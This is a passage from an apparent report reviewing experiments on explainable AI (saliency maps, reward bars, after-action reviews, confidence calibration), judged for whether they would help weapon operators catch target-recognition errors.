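Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University studied software agents that play strategy games. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), they recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. The agent was a tank in the middle of a map with an object in each of four quadrants, and it had to attack one of them every turn. It had learned to play through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score.

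The researchers gave some participants saliency maps, which here highlighted parts of the game map. Others got reward bars. Before attacking, the agent estimated how many points each option would eventually earn, and the estimate was a sum of six parts:

total value of an attack = value from damaging enemy forts + value from destroying enemy forts + the same two values for friendly forts + the same two for towns and cities

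The bars showed each part separately for every option, so a participant could see, for instance, that the agent passed up one target because it expected a large penalty for hitting its own side. A third group saw both the maps and the bars, and a control group saw neither.

All participants went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they saw the map, predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, and then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric.

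Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 200 experiments. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

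The part of the study closest to diagnosis concerned a real flaw in the agent. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random and so hit its own side. Afterwards it kept predicting penalties for friendly damage even when it was attacking an enemy, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". The bars showed this plainly. Eight participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen the bars, so the explanation did reveal something that people could not otherwise find. But about half of the 124 participants had seen the bars, so roughly seven in eight of those people saw the evidence repeatedly and did not mention the flaw.

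Better descriptions did not lead to reliable predictions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. When the agent acted counter-intuitively, such as by attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than random guessing. In three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with no explanation were the most accurate. In one of these, a control participant predicted correctly by reasoning that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen about the agent and predicted wrongly.

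The extra information also took time. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. At every decision, the group with both explanations took longer than Anderson and colleagues would have expected from adding up the delays that each explanation caused on its own. This group ran out of time on 17 of its roughly 430 decisions, against 10 timeouts for the other three groups together. Most decisions were made in time, but even eight minutes is far longer than an air-defence crew usually gets.

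### Finding flaws after the event

The Oregon State researchers suspected that people struggled partly because the agent had no coherent plan to understand. It assigned a value to each option but did not predict what would happen next. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) describes a second agent for a game built in StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and send them down two lanes towards each other's bases. Before each purchase, this agent predicted the next two game states for a range of possible moves, and the display showed these predictions as a branching tree.

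The team gave 11 students this tree and another 11 a version without the agent's predictions of the future. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the second group, and reported nine flaws, compared with four. The study was small, and the count of flaws included remarks that the explanation was confusing. It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to target recognition, because a detector that labels one image does not plan ahead and so has no such tree to display.

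Dodge and colleagues then noticed that participants were spending effort on deciding how to examine the agent, as well as on the examination itself. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training. In the AI version, a facilitator explains the rules and the agent's goal. For each decision, the reviewer then describes what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. The review ends with lessons from all the decisions together.

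*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had no background in AI. Everyone watched a replay of the same game and saw the same tree of predictions. Participants were randomly assigned either to work through the review questions or to search for problems in their own way. The tree contained ten flaws, five at each of two decisions. In one flaw, the agent expected its opponent to gain two troops of a certain type from one building in a single round, which the rules do not allow.

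| | Without the review procedure | With the review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten flaws found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reported problems that were real flaws | 12% | 18% |

People who followed the procedure found more flaws, with no more false alarms per real flaw found. Each of the ten flaws was found by more of them than other participants. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find a given flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the average share of flaws found rose about threefold. They also spent significantly longer on both decisions, which may explain some of the improvement.

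Both groups had large advantages over a weapon crew. The researchers had told them that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, so nobody had to notice that something was wrong. The replay paused at the two decisions that contained flaws. After a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, participants could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. The flaws came from the agent's real behaviour, but the researchers exaggerated the subtle ones because people in pilot sessions had rarely found some flaws. Even then, people using the better method missed about three-quarters of them. Khanna and colleagues think two hours was probably too short.

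This makes the procedure a poor model for real-time diagnosis, but it is promising for use between engagements. A crew that reviewed yesterday's detections might learn that the system misidentifies cranes as launchers, and would then only need to remember that today. The review would work best where somebody can find out what the vehicles were. Participants in the game could check a prediction against the rules, but a crew reviewing old footage may have no comparable way to check the system's detections.

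### Searching for images with saliency maps

Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley team, ran a study closer to an intelligence analyst's work. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues asked 476 Mechanical Turk workers to search about 123,000 everyday photographs. Each worker received a picture of an object, such as a fork or a laptop, and had to find at least 12 more pictures containing that kind of object. The software returned the photographs it ranked most similar. The worker marked each as relevant or not, and the software reordered the rest using these marks.

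Each worker did one search without explanations and one with saliency maps that highlighted the parts of each photograph most similar to the original picture. A map could show that the software had picked a photograph because of the table rather than the fork. The worker could then withhold a positive mark so the software would not learn the wrong thing.

| Type of object | Images found, no maps | Images found, with maps | Seconds taken, no maps | Seconds taken, with maps |
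|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually in cluttered scenes | 17.7 | 18.9 | 441 | 589 |
| Small | 17.9 | 18.6 | 491 | 626 |

After adjusting for how often each kind of search came up, Vasu and colleagues estimated a 6.5 percent gain in cluttered scenes. They describe their study as the first large one to show that saliency maps improve performance on a realistic interactive task. The gain came almost entirely from objects that were both small and in clutter, such as forks, spoons and books. The maps made almost no difference to the number of images found in uncluttered scenes, which fits Turek's conclusion that explanations help only when people need them.

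The statistical evidence is thin. The p-value for cluttered scenes was 0.09, which met the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but not the usual 0.05, and for small objects it was 0.18. The researchers also chose the kinds of object after a pilot suggested that maps helped more with varied scenes, so a random set of objects might have shown a smaller gain.

Workers also took about a third longer on the cluttered scenes when they had maps, so they found 1.9 images a minute instead of 2.4. Vasu and colleagues did not test whether people without maps would have caught up if they had searched for the extra two and a half minutes. An analyst with plenty of time might accept the slower pace of working with maps, but a crew with a fixed deadline could find fewer targets with them.

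The questionnaires show why users' opinions are an unreliable guide. Although 83 percent of workers agreed that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks", 58 percent said they would prefer to repeat the task with maps and 60 percent said they would prefer to repeat it without them. Workers answered the two preference questions after different searches, but many must have agreed with both.

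### Serving operators, time limits and engagements

None of the Oregon State or Kitware experiments involved serving weapon operators or required anyone to fire, hold fire or stop an engagement. The participants were students, gamers and online workers. In the tank game they predicted which target the agent would attack, but they could not prevent the attack. Anderson and colleagues set the shortest time limit, eight minutes per decision. According to Gunning and Aha, though, Oregon State had designed its interface for test pilots checking whether a system was ready for use.

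A team led by Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, did test practising radiologists. Its software explained a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is common in battlefield injuries, by showing the radiologist similar images from its training data. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than whether the patient had the condition. A radiologist who can anticipate the software's mistakes is well placed to overrule them, but one who can predict its answer and is less sure about the patient may simply agree with it. Turek's summary does not distinguish between these possibilities.

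The drone project at the Palo Alto Research Center came closer to military operations. In simulation, AI-controlled drones carried supplies to units in mountainous country, and users chose which of two imperfect drones suited a mission better. The system described the advantages of each drone's plan in words and marked risky obstacles on a map. Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that drone operators and analysts would evaluate it. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, report that explanations given after the decision only slightly affected how well people learned to pick the better drone themselves. On reflection, they favour giving explanations before people decide.

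Their argument is good, and it applies to most of the experiments on agents. An explanation that arrives after the decision can only help with the next one, and the user has to generalize from it. An operator at a console needs help with the label on the screen now but, unlike the drone users, may have a missile approaching and too little time to read an explanation.

The retrospective divides the 12,700 participants by whether a researcher supervised them and gives no breakdown by occupation. Some of the 1,900 supervised people may have been in the armed forces. Even so, a weapon program could not use these experiments as evidence for an explanation display, since they tested neither weapon operators nor the pace at which operators would have to work. Trained operators might do better than the gamers, because their question is often narrower ("is that a launcher?") and they know what the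 answer should look like, or worse, because they would have seconds instead of half an hour.

### What became of the work

DARPA gathered the teams' code, papers and data into a public collection, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists items ranging from a self-driving controller that explains its actions in sentences to sets of images with human-written explanations. Kitware developed the saliency-map part into a software package, which *Xaitk-Saliency* demonstrates on tasks such as comparing two object detectors.

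DARPA had set out to help analysts and operators, but XAITK describes the saliency package as a tool for data scientists and developers. The package focuses on black-box methods because testers often can't see inside the system they are testing. It later moved into JATIC, a Pentagon effort to supply tools for testing AI, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. JATIC also includes a second toolkit that alters images to imitate the effects of particular sensors and conditions, so that testers can see how a model performs under them.

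This work is well suited to testers, who can spend a morning on one suspicious image and can document faults in the manual or report them to the developers before any crew encounters them. One of the program's tools, from Carnegie Mellon University, helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which somebody has secretly trained to give a wrong answer when a certain pattern appears in the image. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems.

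Saliency maps also suit testers better than operators because they can take a long time to compute. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* warns that a reasonable map for a single image may require running the model 1,000 times or more, with a different part of the image hidden each time. If a detector needs 20 milliseconds per image, 1,000 consecutive runs would take 20 seconds, about all the time the Patriot crew in the Tornado case would have had for checking. More hardware could shorten this by processing many versions of the image at once, and other methods need fewer runs. The tutorial recommends saving the maps for a few interesting images, such as those where two models disagree, and notes that a person still has to interpret them.

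The psychology team went on to write about how to test people and AI systems together. Its later work includes recommendations that members presented with other researchers at a 2022 conference on military command and control, and a 2023 article on the minimum rigour such tests need (Clancey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*). In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office, whose job includes checking that weapons work in the hands of the troops who will use them, featured the program on its website and named Turek as project lead (DOT&E, *XAI*, 2022).

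Turek had meanwhile turned to the problem of judging decisions when experts disagree about the right answer. In the second half of his 2021 slides, he proposes giving the same scenarios to a group of trusted human decision-makers and to the person or AI under test, then measuring how closely their responses match. He lists uncertainty, conflicting advice and time pressure among the things that make such decisions hard.

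## Saliency maps as a tool for catching errors

The maps in Kitware's experiment showed people which parts of a photograph had led the software to pick it. A weapon operator could use the same kind of map to check a detector's labels. If the detector reports a launcher but the map's bright area lies on the trees behind the vehicle, the operator has a reason to doubt the label even without recognizing the vehicle. Whether this works depends on how the software makes the map, whether the map reflects what the network actually used, and whether people who see the map reject more wrong labels.

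### From feature maps to a heat map

The most common method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values wherever one particular feature appears. Grad-CAM usually takes the last stack in the network that still keeps the layout of the image, and then follows five steps:

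1. Choose a class, such as launcher, and take its logit.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the logit would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

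For each cell, the last two steps amount to

saliency = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where A is a feature map's value in that cell and w is its weight.

Suppose a drone photographs the invented crane truck from above, and the network has only two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to a heavy chassis and has the value 4 at the top left, where the chassis is. The other responds to open metal lattice and has the value 2 at the bottom right, where the boom ends. The four gradients for the chassis map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Lattice appeared mostly on ordinary trucks in the training images, and the gradients for its map average −0.25, so lattice counts against "launcher".

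| Cell | Chassis map | Times 0.5 | Lattice map | Times −0.25 | Total | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The finished map has one bright patch, on the chassis. The network also responded to the boom, which lowered the launcher logit, but the last step of Grad-CAM removed every trace of this. The operator therefore sees only the evidence for the label. Grad-CAM drops negative values by design, because it is meant to show what supports a class. Software could draw them in a second colour, but the crew would then have two patterns to interpret.

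Programs also usually rescale each map so that its strongest cell gets the brightest colour. If a real launcher had produced a 5 in the top left cell where the crane produced a 2, the two maps would look the same. Softmax hid the same difference in the confidence scores.

Real feature maps are finer than this but still coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used network, the last stack has 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input image. A distant vehicle could fit inside one cell.

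Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Stramandinoli and colleagues, the Raytheon researchers who want explanations for target analysts, describe one called LIME, a form of model induction. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, replaces random patches with a plain colour and assigns each patch a number showing how much it raised or lowered the score.

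If hiding the crane's chassis cuts the launcher score from 0.95 to 0.30, the chassis was important to that score. Hiding the boom might raise the score to 0.99. LIME records such evidence against the label, but the boom would look unimportant because a score of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. The network may also react to the patch used to hide a part, since a plain patch in the middle of a vehicle is unlike anything in the training images.

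LIME runs the network many times to explain one image, whereas Grad-CAM runs it once and then makes one backward pass to compute the gradients. A console could therefore show a Grad-CAM map almost immediately, and most of the delay would come from the operator reading it.

### The right region with the wrong label

A saliency map can show that a network responded to the wrong part of an image, such as the forest around a launcher. The error is harder to spot when the network mistakes a crane for a launcher, because the map highlights the chassis, as it would for a real launcher. Müller (2024) explains in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that these maps show where a network is attending but not what it does with the information there. Müller reviewed an experiment by Colin and colleagues that used a network that often confused two similar species of fox. Participants who saw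 its maps got no better at predicting which species it would choose.

A sensible-looking map can also give people false reassurance. Ray and colleagues, whose work is also in Müller's review, found that people tended to infer that an AI was correct when its map pointed at relevant parts of the image. An operator who sees the bright patch on the crane may trust the label more than they would without a map.

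### Does the map reflect the network?

Using a saliency map to catch errors assumes that the map shows what influenced the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers. A randomized network has lost everything it learned, so its maps should change. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those of another popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly did. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which look meaningful to a person even when the network's weights are random.

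Researchers now often use a deletion test, which evaluates one map at a time. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered an image with random noise in 100 steps of 1 percent each, starting with the areas the map ranked highest, and recorded the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence drops early, so the area under the confidence curve is small. The test has the same weakness as LIME's patches, because the noise makes the image unlike the training data and could lower confidence by itself.

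Another test of saliency maps is whether they agree with human experts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Rajpurkar, Lungren, Saporta and their colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating signs of chest disease in X-rays, and all seven did worse. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. A map that disagrees with the radiologists may still be faithful, because the network may have relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. But a doctor looking at one map cannot tell whether the map or the network is wrong, and a weapon operator would have the same difficulty.

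A faithful map may still be useless to people. Müller reports that automated measures of map quality typically disagree with the results of user experiments. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, argues that researchers still have not agreed on what the maps are for. It distinguishes maps that show why the network chose a label from maps that show why it chose that label over another. An operator looking at the crane wants a map of the second kind, showing why the network chose "launcher" over "crane". The software can't draw that map, because "crane" is not one of the network's labels. It could compare "launcher" with "truck", which might at least highlight the lattice.

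### What 68 experiments found

Müller, an engineering psychologist at TU Dresden, searched the literature in February 2024 and found 68 user studies of saliency maps in 52 publications. The review covers only how well people performed with the maps, such as how often they answered correctly or how long they took, and not whether they liked the maps.

In 47 of the studies, researchers compared saliency maps with giving no explanation. They found benefits in 55 percent of these studies, no effect in 70 percent and harm in 30 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because results could differ between conditions in the same study. They show how often an effect appeared but not how large it was. Müller warns against reading much into them. The quality of the studies is another reason for caution, since researchers reported any statistical analysis in only about half of them.

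The results depended much more on the task. Maps helped fairly often with tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or deciding whether it relied on something it shouldn't, especially when people were looking for biases. They rarely helped with tasks about the image, such as naming the bird in a photograph. The few successes in ordinary classification came mostly from comparisons with weak baselines, such as random guessing.

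Müller's explanation is that a map only shows locations. This helps people work out what the AI relied on, but people classifying an everyday object can already see where to look. On difficult images, people often know where to look but not how to interpret what they see. In a study by Chu and colleagues, maps did not help participants estimate people's ages from photographs. Müller suggests that participants had noticed the wrinkles but could not translate them into an age.

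In tasks about the AI, maps were usually more useful when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. Sayres and colleagues gave maps to doctors who were checking photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The maps made the doctors more accurate when there was damage and less accurate when there was none. They led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy eyes, which is the same kind of mistake as reporting a launcher that isn't there.

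The cause of the error matters as well. Müller's findings line up fairly closely with the failures a weapon operator might face.

| Cause of the AI's error | A weapon operator's version | What maps did for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Trees trigger "launcher" | Often helped people notice the reliance, but made it harder to guess which wrong label the AI would give |
| Object unlike the training data | The crane truck | Little help; people tended to ignore the map and go by the label |
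| Two classes that look alike | Two similar vehicles | No help in predicting which label the AI would choose |
| Image altered to fool the AI | Deceptive markings on a vehicle | Helped people predict the AI's errors in one study, but made them agree with wrong labels in others |

Maps are therefore weakest on unfamiliar objects and lookalikes, where detectors make many of their most confident mistakes.

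A weapon operator mainly needs to decide whether an object in the image is, say, a launcher. If the image is clear, the operator can do this without a saliency map. If it is blurry, the map shows which part of the blur mattered to the network, but the operator still has to decide what the blur is. Older research on inspection tasks has shown that bright marks help people find targets when the marks are in the right place, but a detector's box already marks the location.

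Operators also question the AI itself when one false launcher detection makes them doubt its other detections. Saliency maps might help if they highlighted the same smear on the lens for every false detection, and Müller's evidence is most favourable for this use. But the crew would need a pause to compare several maps.

Most participants in these studies were members of the public, and only about 9 percent of the studies involved specialists working in their own field. Trained operators might do better with maps, but the specialists in Müller's review mostly did not.

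### Rejecting a wrong output

Most experiments in Müller's review used networks that label a whole image, whereas weapon consoles are more likely to use detectors. Qi and colleagues tested a detector, YOLOv5s, with 68 people and pictures of unusual road scenes. Participants saw each scene with the real vehicles outlined and predicted which ones the detector would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They then studied 32 images on which coloured boxes marked the detector's correct detections, misses and false alarms. Some participants could also switch to a saliency map. Everyone then made predictions about new scenes.

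Training made participants better at predicting false alarms, but saliency maps did not improve their predictions further. Qi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and concluded that people already looked at the features that mattered to the detector and could infer its reasons without a map. Participants did not get better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, with or without maps. Saliency maps usually leave missed objects unmarked, so they would not help an operator find a launcher the detector missed.

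The useful part of the training was probably the record of the detector's mistakes. Qi and colleagues had no group that practised without seeing the detector's output, so some of the gain could have come from practice alone. Still, the result supports having crews review past detections, which needs no explanation software.

Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to intelligence work in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*. TraffickCam is a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel rooms in photographs connected with human trafficking. Participants tried to identify the hotels shown in four photographs, with no time limit. One group could press a button on any result to see which regions had led the software to rate two rooms as similar.

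The maps changed neither accuracy nor confidence. The researchers compared 26 people without maps and 19 who had used them, so they could have missed a small benefit. They excluded seven people who had access to the maps but never opened one, so even participants who chose to look at the maps did no better. Participants who knew more about AI did better at the task and used the maps less.

In one of the researchers' examples, the map could mislead an operator. The software matched two rooms from different hotels, and the map highlighted the decorative scarves across the beds. The stripes on the scarves differed, and so did the lamps outside the highlighted area. Someone who followed the map would have noticed the similarity between the scarves first and might never have looked at the lamps.

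People may also barely look at an explanation. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) were right 65.5 percent of the time before they saw an AI's suggestion and 72.3 percent afterwards. Many missed an attention test hidden in the explanations. The researchers admit they had hidden it too well, but some participants spent only a few seconds on the explanations, and many seem to have decided after only a glance at the data and the suggestion.

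### Mines, aircraft and drones

The most direct military test concerns sea mines. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), Richard, Habonneau and colleagues had operators classify sonar images of the seabed with different amounts of help, from none to a neural network's label with a heat map. The network was about as accurate as human experts. There was reason to expect a heat map to help, because sonar images are much harder to check by eye than photographs.

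The maps did not improve the operators' classifications and made them slower, though half of the operators saw some use in them. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which describes closely related tests, lists correct classifications, false alarms and time taken as the measures, so the lack of improvement covers more than a single accuracy score. Mine hunters can usually take a little longer over an image because a mine on the seabed doesn't move, but an air-defence crew with a few seconds for each track could not.

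Only about 15 percent of the studies in Müller's review recorded how long people took. The doctors in Sayres and colleagues' study worked faster with maps, but Kitware's searchers were slower. An operator can read a map quickly by checking only whether the bright patch is on the vehicle, but that would not catch the error with the crane.

Stramandinoli and colleagues tried saliency maps on aircraft in satellite images but did not test the maps with analysts. They could not see inside the classifier they wanted to explain, so they trained a second network to stand in for it and applied Grad-CAM to that network. The images came from RarePlanes, a public dataset with 14,700 hand-labeled aircraft, and the second network learned to count engines, from zero to four.

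In some images, the map sensibly covered the wings, engines and tail. In others, it was nearly blank, marked the edge of the picture or focused on one wing. A stand-in that counted tail fins seemed not to work at all. The usual risk of explaining one model through another is greater here because, as Stramandinoli and colleagues describe their prototype, the stand-in learned from labelled images in the collection and so would not necessarily repeat the original classifier's mistakes.

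They conclude that current methods are inadequate and that analysts need explanations in terms they already use, such as parts of an aircraft. Müller's review gives this some support. In every study that combined maps with information about what the network had recognized in the bright area, such as similar training images, people did better than with ordinary maps, though many of these studies were designed to show the new method's advantages. For the crane, three training photographs of launchers with long tubes might make the mismatch obvious, but an operator would need a few more seconds to look at them.

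Explanations in plain sentences are easier to take in, but a study of drones suggests that this ease can be a problem. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with experience of AI to check warnings of attacks on a drone's communications. A set of decision trees generated the warnings from radio traffic and flight data. There was no image to map, so the software computed how much each measurement had contributed to a warning, which is the same idea as a saliency map applied to a list of numbers.

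Nguyen and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. The first saw only the software's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with charts of the contributions and tools for testing what would change the verdict. The third could question a language model that used the same information and answered in sentences. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the software had right and six wrong, and answered both before and after using the interface. The researchers included high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct verdicts so that participants could not simply go by the confidence score.

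| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first answers kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved overall accuracy, mostly by making people agree more with the software, which brought them up to its own accuracy of 70 percent. The cases that matter for catching errors are those where the software was wrong and the participant had been right. In these cases, explanations led participants to keep fewer of their correct answers, and the conversation had the largest effect. Participants varied widely and each group had about 19 people, so the three-point accuracy gap between the dashboard and the conversation means little. The drop in correct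 answers kept is much larger.

The participants were auditing alerts after an incident, so a crew under time pressure might rely on the software even more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making it harder for operators to agree quickly when the software's confidence is low, for example by requiring them to match its output to a specific trend in the charts before confirming a countermeasure.

### Testers, investigators and instructors

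Defenders of saliency maps can reply that these experiments give the maps to the wrong people. Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks about the AI, and testing is such a task. Professional developers told interviewers that maps helped them spot unreasonable attention and form hypotheses about which features a network used. In experiments, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased system for sale, though they did not reject it completely.

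Target-recognition researchers already use explanations to catch errors. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, presents tools to examine how much a network's labels for military vehicles in radar images depend on the target, its shadow and the background. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (2023) applies LIME to the same kind of image to find irrelevant background correlations. Arhant's *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users* (2024) describes using saliency maps to find biases in networks that analyse sonar images for mine hunting. Saliency maps are best at revealing problems such as reliance on the background.

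The maps' weaknesses affect testers too. Müller reports that developers sometimes found one apparent problem in a few images and stopped looking for others. The maps are also little help with objects outside the training data, so a tester could approve every map and still send a crew a detector that misclassifies cranes as launchers.

Researchers are also trying to make inspection quicker and more natural. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), six people looked for weaknesses in object detectors using augmented reality, which displayed explanations in the scene around them. They could watch the detector live or save a view to inspect later. Five of the six rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, so the study provides little evidence of how a weapon crew would cope.

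Investigators have an advantage over testers and operators because they already know which label was wrong. They can compare its saliency map with hundreds from correct labels, hide parts of the image and run the network again. For this they need the original image and the exact version of the network, since retraining can change both the label and the map. A weapon system would have to store the image and the network version for every engagement, much as the data tapes on the Vincennes preserved what Aegis had recorded.

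Operators could still benefit from maps before an engagement. In two of the studies Müller reviewed, people practiced telling similar things apart, such as species of butterflies or birds, with maps as feedback. They then classified new images more accurately. An instructor could use maps in the same way to teach crews where to look to tell a launcher from vehicles that resemble it. The instructor would first have to check that the network identifies those vehicles correctly and for the right reasons, or the crew would learn its mistakes.

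## Confidence figures and other uncertainty displays

An operator can read a number much faster than a heat map, and detectors already produce a confidence score for every box. If that score dropped whenever the network was likely to be wrong, the operator could quickly notice trouble. Engineers can adjust the score to bring it closer to this ideal. They can also show a list of possible labels or a warning that the object looks unlike anything in the training data.

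### What a score of 0.8 should mean

If a calibrated network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

Engineers check this on images whose true labels they know. They sort the predictions into bins by score, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives larger bins more weight:

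ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and the sum runs over all bins. An ECE of 0 means average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a launcher detector makes 200 detections in a test. Half have scores averaging 0.95, and 80 of those 100 are right. The other half average 0.65, and 60 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. This average understates the problem because the larger gap is among the high scores, which a crew is most likely to act on. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap instead.

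A perfectly calibrated system can still fail on a whole class of objects. If 95 of 100 detections scored at 0.95 are right, those scores are perfectly calibrated, but the five errors could be the only five cranes in the test. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a system could also be calibrated by giving every input the same score, equal to its overall rate of correct answers. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that calibration measurements are unreliable when there are few test images. A weapon program may have very few images of the enemy vehicles it most wants to recognize.

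### Rescaling and averaging

The cheapest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

score = softmax(logits / T)

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, T, chosen to best fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers high confidence scores. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the expected calibration error of a network that identifies birds from 9.2 to 1.9 percent. The predicted label never changes, because the largest logit stays the largest.

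Dividing by a temperature of 2 changes the launcher's logits from 6, 2 and 1 to 3, 1 and 0.5, and the crane truck's logits from 4.5, 1 and 0.5 to 2.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Vehicle | "Launcher" score, T = 1 | "Launcher" score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real launcher | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Crane truck | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Both scores are lower, but nothing marks the crane as unknown. An operator could reject anything scored under 0.8, which would catch this crane but also exclude some real launchers. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states more generally that rescaling corrects the scale of the confidence but does not enable the network to detect unfamiliar inputs.

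Confidence scores can also be too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that several newer image networks are underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. A crew that had learned to discount an older detector's scores would have to unlearn the habit after upgrading to an underconfident one.

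Ensembles take more computing because engineers train several networks separately and average their scores. If three networks scored the crane as a launcher at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45, the console would show 0.70 and could also show that the networks disagreed. That disagreement is useful evidence, but networks trained on the same photographs may all make the same mistake about the crane.

### When the weather or the sensor changes

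Engineers choose a temperature using the images they have, but the crew then uses the detector somewhere else. Lehmann and colleagues measured how a change in conditions affects accuracy on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image networks, trained only a small final layer for each task, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images in five grades of severity. The networks' average accuracy was 84 percent on clear images, 34 percent at the third grade of cloud and 15 percent at the fifth.

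The scores fell much more slowly, so almost every network became overconfident. The table gives the average ECE for networks first trained on satellite or aerial images and for those first trained on everyday photographs.

| First trained on | ECE, clear images | ECE, third grade of cloud | Same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

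The two groups were equally well calibrated on clear images, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have revealed the difference. Temperature scaling did not improve either group's calibration under cloud, because Lehmann and colleagues had set the temperature on clear images, as a weapon program probably would. A more elaborate final layer roughly halved the expected calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

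They also tested the obvious way to use a score, which is to accept the confident labels and send the rest to a person. On clear images, setting aside the least confident tenth made the remaining labels more accurate. This benefit shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because the network gave high scores to its errors. An operator who checked only the low-scoring labels would miss those errors.

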